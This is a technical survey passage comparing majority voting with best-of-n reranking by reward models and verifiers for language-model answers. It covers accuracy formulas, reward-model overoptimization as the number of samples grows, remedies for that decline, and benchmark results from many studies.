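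A different kind of question shows each rate to be unavoidable. The hard case for voting has two answers with nearly equal probabilities, (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2. After 1/Δ² samples, the correct answer's expected lead is only about one standard deviation, so it still trails roughly 16% of the time. A perfect scorer needs about five samples in this case, however small Δ is, because about half the samples are correct. The hard case for best-of-n has a correct answer with probability barely above Δ and many wrong answers that are each very rare. After 1/Δ samples, the correct answer is still missing about 37% of the time. Voting also needs only a few times 1/Δ samples in this case, because a correct answer that appears twice beats wrong answers that appear once each.

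The theorem assumes that the score is highest only at the correct answer. Huang and colleagues correctly argue that this loses no generality when the correct answer is the most probable one, because each answer's probability, p(a), is then a score with that property. But p(a) isn't known in advance, and the practical way to estimate it is to draw samples and count answers, which is voting. The saving is therefore real only if the scorer has another reliable source of information about correctness, such as the reasoning.

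### What an imperfect scorer converges to

Some scorers only accept or reject a sample, as a set of unit tests does for code. Best-of-n then returns one of the accepted samples at random. Such a scorer might accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. On Question A, where 40% of samples are correct, 36% of all samples would be correct and accepted, and 18% would be wrong and accepted, so two thirds of the accepted samples would be correct. Once n is large enough that at least one sample almost always passes, accuracy stays at 67% as n grows.

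What matters is the ratio of the two acceptance rates, L, which is 0.90/0.30 = 3 here. If correct solutions are L times as likely as wrong ones to get the highest scores, then as n grows,

accuracy → pL / (pL + 1 − p).

The scorer multiplies the odds of a correct answer by L. With L = 3, the odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%, on Question A and from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%, on Question B. As the number of samples grows, voting tends to 100% on Question A and zero on Question B, so this scorer ends up about 33 points less accurate than voting on Question A and 56 points more accurate on Question B. Reaching 95% would take an L of 28.5 on Question A and about 44 on Question B.

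*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies code generation using artificial verifiers of this kind, set to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If they accepted every correct program, L would be 1.33, 2 or 4, and accuracy on a question like A would level off at 47%, 57% or 73%. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simple case with two equally likely answers, that rejecting more wrong answers raises best-of-n accuracy for every n of two or more.

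Most scorers give graded scores. For these, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact accuracy of best-of-n from the scorer's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. For one question, the curve plots T, the share of correct solutions scoring above a threshold, against F, the share of wrong solutions scoring above it, as the threshold gradually falls from above the highest score. A useless scorer gives a straight diagonal, and a good one gives a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. L is the slope of the curve at its starting point, where both shares are close to zero.

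Their formula follows from asking how a wrong sample can win. Any one of the n samples is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, the share F of wrong solutions that score higher is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each other sample scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)),

and the wrong sample wins if all n − 1 others do. Adding this up over the n samples gives

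accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF.

For a perfect scorer, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage. As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) vanishes except where F is close to zero, so the integral depends only on the start of the curve and approaches the limit above. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the curve rises vertically at the start and accuracy tends to 100%.

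### Why results at small n don't carry over

With two samples, accuracy depends instead on the scorer's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Accuracy equals p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC. Two scorers can have the same AUC and very different values of L. The lenient verifier from the example, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, has an AUC of 0.8. So would a strict verifier that accepts 60% of correct solutions and no wrong ones.

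| Samples | Question A, lenient | Question A, strict | Question B, lenient | Question B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 64% | 74% | 53% | 61% |
| 10 | 67% | 95% | 56% | 88% |
| Limit | 67% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

These verifiers perform the same with two samples, but one performs far better with ten. Dorner and colleagues proved the stronger result that if a verifier's accuracy levels off below 100%, then for any number of samples there are other verifiers that perform almost identically up to that number, but whose accuracy eventually tends to zero or to 100%.

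The researchers also tested the theory on single GSM8K questions. For each question, they drew 1,000 solutions, had language models reason about each one and rate it from 0 to 10, and averaged five ratings per solution. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same with different judges up to three samples, then diverged. The formula predicted the accuracy closely, but the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same 1,000 solutions they used to simulate best-of-n, so the match is stronger evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the formula can forecast accuracy. On the whole GSM8K test set, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but their results diverged as the number of samples grew.

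Rejection sampling draws solutions until one scores above a threshold, instead of drawing a fixed number n. Dorner and colleagues proved that it tends to the same limit as best-of-n and, if the ROC curve never gets steeper from left to right, does at least as well for the same average number of samples. However, nobody knows in advance how many samples a question will take, and the draws are harder to run in parallel.

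For this rule, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derived how far accuracy falls short of 100%. When nothing limits how far the chosen answers may depart from the generator's usual output, the shortfall is

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s),

where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (Youden's index) and s is the share of all samples that the verifier accepts. J is 0.6 for both the lenient and the strict verifier. On Question A, the lenient one accepts 54% of samples and falls short by 33 points, which is the 67% limit again. The strict one accepts 24% and doesn't fall short at all, but it needs 4.2 draws on average instead of 1.9.

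L depends on the scorer and the question, and it is not guaranteed to exceed one. In one problem from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 instead of ten, because it did not account for Bob having two balls of the matching colour. The process reward model gave this solution a high score. If solutions with such a mistake are common at the very top of the ranking, L can fall below one. At L = 0.5, best-of-n accuracy on Question A would tend to 25%, worse than the 40% from a single sample.

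## Why reranking can get worse as samples are added

Suppose 1% of the samples on Question A are fooling samples, wrong solutions that the scorer rates above every correct one. The scorer is otherwise perfect. It rates the correct solutions, which are 40% of all samples, above the other 59%, which are ordinary wrong solutions. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer whenever the batch contains at least one correct solution and no fooling sample. A batch has no fooling sample with probability 0.99^n, but some of those batches consist entirely of ordinary wrong solutions, which happens with probability 0.59^n. Therefore

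accuracy = 0.99^n − 0.59^n.

| Samples | 1% fooling samples | 0.1% fooling samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 63% | 64% |
| 8 | 91% | 98% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |

With the 1% flaw, accuracy peaks at eight samples, and by 100 it is lower than for a single sample. This scorer would still look excellent in pairwise comparisons, with an AUC of 0.98. A single sample that fools the scorer determines the chosen answer, whereas in majority voting it would add only one vote, and a set of 100 samples includes at least one such sample 63% of the time. In general, a flaw that affects a share f of samples begins to dominate after about 1/f samples. Making the flaw ten times rarer moves the peak only from eight samples to twelve, but the decline then takes about ten times as many samples.

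Averaging over a test set makes the effect look smaller. Suppose every question is like Question A, except that only one in ten has the 1% flaw and the scorer is perfect on the rest. Average accuracy peaks at almost 99% with 12 samples, drops to 94% with 100, and levels off at 90% because best-of-n eventually gets every question with the flaw wrong.

### The first measured declines

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K with their six-billion-parameter scorer rose up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to drop. Most of the gain came from the first 100 solutions. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighed the benefit of searching further. "Adversarial" describes only the solutions' effect, since the generator had not been trained to deceive the scorer. The researchers also tried a vote among the top-ranked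 solutions.

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such a curve in detail is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its ratings as true quality. They had it choose the better reply in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then used best-of-n to select replies by a small model's ratings, and measured the quality of those replies by the large model's ratings.

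### How far best-of-n moves from the generator

Gao and his colleagues measured the strength of selection by how much best-of-n changes the distribution of replies. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that the generator writes reply y, q(y) is the probability that best-of-n returns it, and log is the natural logarithm. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as best-of-n favours replies that the generator seldom writes.

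The value for best-of-n follows from the ranking. Let u be the share of the generator's output that scores below a given reply. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the highest-scoring of n draws, its density is n·u^(n−1), so q/p also equals n·u^(n−1). The average of log u for such a winner is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for ten samples, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000.

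Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this widely used formula is only an upper bound. If a generator has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as samples are added. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice, which is usually true of long solutions but not of final answers. On Question A, a perfect scorer can move the distribution of final answers by at most log(1/0.4), or 0.92, however many samples it ranks.

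The bound also depends on the measure used. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for several other measures. For example, if p and q are swapped in the definition of KL, the bound is n − 1 − log n, which is about 94 at 100 samples.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that, with n samples, the scorer ranks the chosen reply above a fresh sample with probability at most n/(n + 1). This limit is 91% for ten samples and 99% for 100. Beyond 100, extra samples can add little to this win rate even if the scorer ranks replies correctly, but they can still include rare replies that the scorer overrates.

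### A fitted curve for the decline

With d as the square root of KL, Gao and his colleagues found that the gain in true quality over a single sample followed

gain = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it by running best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, and its prediction held.

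Such a decline is gradual because d grows slowly with n. If the curve peaked at 1,000 samples, best-of-n would still keep about 91% of the peak gain at 60,000. The drop in the fooling-sample example is much steeper because that example covers a single question on which every top-rated sample is wrong.

Larger scorers had a smaller β, so their ratings stayed more reliable under selection. More training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Replies from a six-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than those from a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same KL for both.

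Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much selection can improve replies when the scorer has a given amount of training data. They trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and applied best-of-n to as many as 8,192 replies per prompt. The gain at the best n grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest scorer, log M itself fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

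Their theory gives a ceiling on the gain,

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2aM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the largest KL allowed, and a is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, stronger selection cannot raise the ceiling. Since K is roughly log n for best-of-n, the useful number of samples can grow at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

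### Steeper falls on reasoning questions

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured much larger declines on questions with definite answers. They generated answers with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and scored them mainly with OASST, a reward model from 2023. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics.

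Accuracy also fell with two newer reward models about the same size as OASST, so OASST's age does not fully explain the decline. The researchers chose OASST because it did better than those two on GSM8K. All three were small, however, so the results provide little evidence about the best current scorers.

In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the problem asks for the difference between Raymond and David. The correct answer is 200 − 100 = 100. The solution that OASST ranked first out of 1,000 used numbered steps but took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. It also didn't follow the instruction to put the final number after a row of hash signs. On another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct solution in the required format 976th out of 1,000.

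Answer format may account for part of the collapse on BigBench-Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would do better than 1.7%. If the scorer gives higher scores to long replies that do not state the answer as instructed, a grading script will mark many of them wrong even when their reasoning is sound. The scorer would still be selecting badly, since the generator did produce replies that passed, but it would not necessarily be selecting worse reasoning.

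### Which scoring errors cause a decline

Random errors alone need not make selection harmful. If each rating is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected quality of a reply always rises with its rating. When the two have equal variance, expected quality rises by half as much as the rating. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore attributes the decline mainly to another kind of error, which occurs when the selected replies are unlike those in the scorer's training data and its ratings stop tracking quality.

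*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers as a competition between the highest-rated correct solution and the highest-rated wrong one. The scorer's AUC determines whether a second sample improves accuracy, while the very top of its ranking determines the accuracy approached as more samples are added. Because the early and later effects of adding samples can differ, accuracy can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

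If the ratings in each group are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls when correct solutions have the higher average but wrong ones have the wider spread. The best wrong rating catches up with the best correct one at about

n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)],

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for correct solutions, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for wrong ones. This is a rough scale for the turning point, and the exact peak may come at a different n.

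n* depends heavily on the difference in spread. Suppose correct ratings average 1.5 points more than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 90 if the standard deviation of wrong ratings is 1.5, but about 66 million if it is 1.25, in which case no ordinary experiment would reveal the decline.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that expected quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem as printed is too general because it allows any relation between ratings and quality. If the only correct solutions were between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the ranking and between the 99th and 99.5th, accuracy would be 12%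 at two samples, 5% at ten and 25% at 140. It would then fall towards zero, changing direction more than once. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once from the bottom of the ranking to the top, as in the fooling-sample example.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal way of choosing. For true quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, their bound is

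shortfall ≤ C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²).

Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary samples, and C is how many times more often the ideal method returns good replies than the generator writes them. For a question with a right answer, C is 1/p, which is 2.5 on Question A. The researchers call C a coverage coefficient, but it is not the chance that at least one sample is correct.

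The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good reply. The second grows because best-of-n can make a reply up to n times as likely as it was under the generator, so an error on rare replies can matter n times as much. If the samples that fool the reward model in the earlier example score 1 and correct ones score just below 1, ε² is about 0.01, and the second term reaches 1, the largest possible shortfall, at 100 samples. The researchers also constructed cases in which the shortfall does grow like the square root of n.

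### Stopping sooner or choosing less greedily

The simplest remedy is to stop adding samples near the peak, which requires finding where the peak is. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the n at which expected quality stops rising. It uses a calibration set of replies with both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, perhaps from a more expensive judge. The true ratings are needed only once, but the result will be reliable only if later questions resemble those in the calibration set.

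Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no true ratings. It fits two bell curves to the scores on a question, treats the one with the higher average as the correct solutions, and calculates the turning point n* from the fit. If the two groups differ in length or style instead of correctness, the estimate of n* will be wrong.

Another option is to keep n large but not always take the top-rated sample. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also tune with HedgeTune, picks each sample with probability proportional to e^(λ × rating). A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random choice. In one simulation, they made the scorer misleading only for the top 5% of replies. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

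The accuracy of soft best-of-n depends on how much the scorer overrates the fooling samples. On Question A, suppose correct solutions score 1, ordinary wrong ones score 0 and fooling samples score 1.01. With λ = 5 and many samples, soft best-of-n is right about 97% of the time. If the fooling samples score 2 instead, accuracy drops to 21% because they are much more likely to be picked.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the same idea on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, a moderate setting improved the observed outcomes over always choosing the highest-scoring action, though the paper describes the benefit as modest. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

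Huang, Block and colleagues use a more elaborate rule, InferenceTimePessimism. It sets a threshold from a batch of samples, then goes through samples one at a time, rejecting any that score below the threshold and accepting the others with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A separate parameter limits how much more likely the rule can make any reply, and this limit no longer rises with n. The researchers proved that the rule's guaranteed quality does not get worse as n grows, and that with the right parameter it matches the best guarantee any method can give, up to a constant factor. Choosing that parameter well requires some knowledge of how accurate the scorer is.

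### Penalising unusual replies

Yu and colleagues instead lower the ratings of replies that look unlike the generator's usual ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a reply, using the generator's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. The training doesn't require knowing which solutions are correct. The network's error is larger for unusual replies than for familiar ones, so they use the size of the error as a penalty, which they call caution.

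This table compares the accuracy of three ways of choosing from 512 samples.

| Test set | Scorer alone | Penalty alone | Scorer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the decline, but the combination still lost 1.5 points from its peak on GSM8K and 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder test sets, ignoring the scorer worked better than combining it with the penalty. Choosing the most typical reply is somewhat like voting, and it would presumably also tend to reject a correct solution that the generator rarely writes.

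Two further tests show that the penalty's effectiveness depends on what the network predicts and how large it is. When the network was trained to predict the output of a random network instead of the scorer's representation, the penalty alone reached only 72.9% on GSM8K at 512 samples. Larger networks that predicted the representation more accurately also gave somewhat worse selections. The researchers think these networks had become good at predicting unusual replies too, so prediction error no longer distinguished those replies from ordinary ones.

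### The case for tuned best-of-n

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that earlier theory makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Huang, Block and colleagues had shown that, in general, best-of-n falls short of the best achievable average quality even with the best choice of n. Sriraman and Block object to how that analysis measures quality and scoring error. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between replies, so there may be no meaningful numerical quality to average. Doubling every rating would also change the squared error, even though best-of-n would make the same choices.

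They instead measure success by win rate, how often the chosen reply beats a reference model's reply, with ties counting as half. They measure error by how often the scorer disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary replies. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than the best method.

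The two papers, which share an author, Adam Block, disagree less than they seem to. For questions that are simply right or wrong, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and the earlier paper had already found that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for such questions. Both papers also prove that the risk from scoring errors grows with n. The new result supports using best-of-n when n is well tuned, but a large n is still risky.

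Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N samples and picks one at random from the top N/M by rating, where M stays fixed as N grows. On Question A with 1% fooling samples and M = 4, a batch of 100 leaves 25 candidates. On average, one of these is a fooling sample, and the rest are almost always correct. Accuracy is about 96% and stays there as N increases, compared with 37% for ordinary best-of-100. Because the rule uses only ranks, how much the fooling samples are overrated doesn't matter. M still needs tuning. With M = 2, the top half would also include many ordinary wrong solutions, and accuracy would settle at 80%.

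### When accuracy does not fall

Adding samples can be safe even with an imperfect scorer if correct solutions dominate the very top of its ranking. In the model of Yano and colleagues, this happens when the ratings of correct solutions have a higher average than those of wrong ones and at least as wide a spread. Accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of samples, n, grows, but generally much more slowly than with a perfect scorer, because the error rate shrinks roughly as a power of n instead of exponentially.

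Stronger scorers did much better in experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues. They generated answers to GSM8K problems with the small model Phi-3-Mini and compared four scorers with a budget of 8,192 samples. The figures are percentage changes from the generator's own accuracy.

| Scorer | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
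| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest scorer and made no clear difference with the two strongest. With the better scorers, best-of-n still gave a gain at 8,192 samples, where OASST had become harmful, though the gain may have been larger at some smaller n.

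## Voting and reranking on the same samples

A fair comparison applies both rules to the same samples, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the rules choose rather than from a better prompt or luckier samples. Reranking is more accurate than voting if the questions that only reranking gets right outnumber the questions that only voting gets right.

Comparing selection methods on different samples can mislead. In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested a rule that favours an answer if the model repeats it for cropped, masked or slightly altered copies of the image. On the TextVQA test set, this rule scored 86.2% and an ordinary vote scored 54.4%. But the altered copies had also supplied extra samples, all short answers without a chain of thought. When Zheng and Kurban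 gave the vote the same number of short answers about the original image, it scored 87.6%, which showed that the gain came from the extra samples and not from the rule.

### How the gap changes with more samples

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and compared three ways of choosing among them: majority voting, an outcome reward model and a process reward model. They repeated the choice on many random subsets of n solutions, for values of n up to 1,000. The process reward model was the most accurate at every n, and its lead over voting widened as n grew. With all 1,860 solutions, it chose correctly on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than voting, although its training set was about ten times larger than the process reward model's.

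The lead widened because a vote is mostly settled after a few dozen samples, while a good scorer can still pick out a rare correct solution when one turns up. In three of the scorer's published successes, the generator reached the right answer in only 1.7%, 4.5% and 5.8% of its solutions. The three published cases where the scorer rated a wrong solution as correct came from problems the generator solved more often, between 13% and 19% of the time.

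This experiment suited reranking unusually well. The researchers built both the generator and the scorer from GPT-4, and they trained the scorer on step labels for the generator's solutions to problems from the same collection as the test problems.

Brown and colleagues instead used a ready-made scorer, ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that ranked highly for reasoning on a public leaderboard. They drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared voting, best-of-n and a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the rule that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With all 10,000 samples, 126 of the 128 problems had a correct answer in the pool, and that rule selected it for 53.

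All three rules levelled off at around 100 samples. A scorer could have used the rare correct samples that came later, but Brown and colleagues describe the reward model's performance as especially poor. The same model, ArmoRM, was the best of the four scorers in the GSM8K experiment by Huang, Block and colleagues, where best-of-n remained useful at 8,192 samples. That experiment measured the gain over a single sample, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote.

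The two studies differ in their generators as well as their scorers, so they don't show which difference mattered most.

### Easy and hard exams

Which rule performs better can depend on the mix of questions. Lightman and colleagues also tested their scorers on 234 questions from exams released after the generator's pretraining data was compiled. Some came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which cover college-level material for American high-school students, and the rest came from two mathematics competitions, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. They applied each rule to 100 samples per question.

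| Exam | Questions | Voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model won on every exam. The outcome reward model beat voting overall, but it lost on all three AP subjects. Across these subjects, voting was right on 116 of 150 questions and the outcome model on about 108. On the AMC, the outcome model was right on about 14 more questions than voting, which more than made up the difference. (The outcome model's overall score implies about 70% on chemistry, so the printed 68.9% may be a slip. Voting is ahead either way.)

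Some of these margins are tiny: voting leads the outcome model by two questions in physics, and the outcome model leads overall by about six. The contrast between the AP exams and the AMC is larger, and it has a plausible explanation. With 100 samples, voting usually returns the model's most probable answer, which was evidently right on most AP questions and wrong on most AMC questions. A scorer therefore had many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one on the AP exams, and many chances to do the reverse on the AMC.

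The results on MATH are similar. Lightman and colleagues sorted the 500 problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest group, the outcome model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, which the researchers attribute to wrong solutions that the model scored too highly. The process reward model's accuracy did not fall on the same samples, and it beat the outcome model in all five groups. Both models gained most from extra samples on the hardest problems, where the generator may need many attempts to produce a convincing correct solution.

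### Scorers that lose to a vote of eight

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues began their study of process reward models after training three, one on human labels and two on rollouts, and finding that none chose better answers from eight samples than majority voting did. They then compared voting with a larger group of scorers on samples from two generators, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its 72-billion-parameter counterpart. The table gives average accuracy over seven test sets. All the scorers are process reward models except Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which is an outcome reward model.

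| Rule or scorer | 7B generator | 72B generator |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 61.6% | 67.7% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 64.2% | 68.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9% | 69.4% |
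| **Majority voting** | **66.2%** | **70.2%** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Coverage | 74.7% | 77.5% |

Nine of the twelve scorers did worse than voting whichever generator produced the samples. With the 7B generator, most of these nine did slightly better than voting on GSM8K, but all nine did worse on Minerva Math. They also did worse by 2.9 to 7.2 points on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. One likely reason is that the MMLU STEM questions are less like the mathematics problems developers usually train such scorers on.

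One of the team's explanations is that a scorer can lose accuracy when it correctly marks down solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. People who checked a sample of solutions with correct answers found faulty steps more often on harder test sets.

This can't be the main reason that the nine scorers lost, because most of them rarely detect such steps, while the team's own two process reward models detect them more often and did much better. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' other explanation, that rollouts produce noisy labels, fits more of the results. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer on one of eight attempts, so the scorer is trained to accept it. But noisy labels don't explain every loss, since the scorer trained on human labels (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K) lost too.

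The way of combining step scores also doesn't seem to matter much. Three of the losing scorers, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the two RLHFlow models, averaged between 63.1% and 64.9% on the 7B generator's samples whether the researchers used the product, the minimum or the last score.

The team also tried prompted judges. In one method, the judge marked every step as right or wrong, and the solution with the highest share of correct steps won. In the other, the judge compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons for eight solutions. On the 7B generator's samples, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 65.3% by marking steps and 67.6% by tournament, compared with 66.2% for voting. On the 72B generator's samples, its tournament score was 70.3%, almost the same as voting. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the 72B generator's samples, the tournament scored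 lower than marking steps, at 67.7% compared with 69.0%.

The nine scorers again scored lower than voting with 64 samples from the 7B generator, on a slightly different group of six test sets. Voting averaged 56.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 56.1%, while the two 72B scorers averaged 59.2% and 60.5%. These averages weight all six sets equally, although two are very small. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B solved four fewer than voting. On the other five sets, it led voting by about 1.7 points on average.

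### Stronger generators and reasoning models

Across the three generators in these experiments, the advantage of reranking with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B over voting shrank as the generator improved. With eight samples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, voting averaged 62.5% and reranking 66.5%. This 4.0-point lead fell to 2.7 points with the 7B mathematics model and 0.6 with the 72B model. The smaller process reward model went from 1.4 points ahead of voting on the 7B model's samples to 0.3 points behind on the 72B model's. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that a 7B reward model has difficulty supervising a 72B generator.

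Learned scorers compare more favourably with voting in AI companies' reports on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results for its first such model, o1, on the 2024 AIME, a pair of 15-question exams for strong high-school mathematics students. A single sample from o1 was right 74% of the time. A vote over 64 samples scored 83%, and a learned scorer choosing from 1,000 samples scored 93%.

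The scorer had about 16 times as many samples as the vote, so the two methods were not compared on the same samples. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, though, because voting usually improves little after the first few dozen samples. The difference between 83% and 93% is about three problems out of 30, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the scorer's advantage.

Majority voting over 64 samples raised o1's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.2% on the physics questions but fell from 69.2% to 68.4% on the biology questions. The earlier o1-preview gained more from voting, rising from 73.3% to 78.3%, about level with o1.

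Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) compares both rules on GPQA. With a learned scorer and the computing budget of 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% overall and 96.5% on the physics questions. Accuracy with the scorer kept rising past the level voting could reach. Neither company describes how it trained its scorer, so it is hard to know whether other developers would see similar gains.

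Results for vision-language models are more mixed. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested three open and two closed models on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. Its version of best-of-n can average the scores of samples that share an answer, so it is not pure reranking.

| Generator | One chain of thought | Voting | Best-of-n |
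|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 69.7% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Mulberry-8B (open) | 62.1% | 70.6% | 64.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B (open) | 63.0% | 73.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 84.8% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 65.9% | 68.3% | 72.5% |

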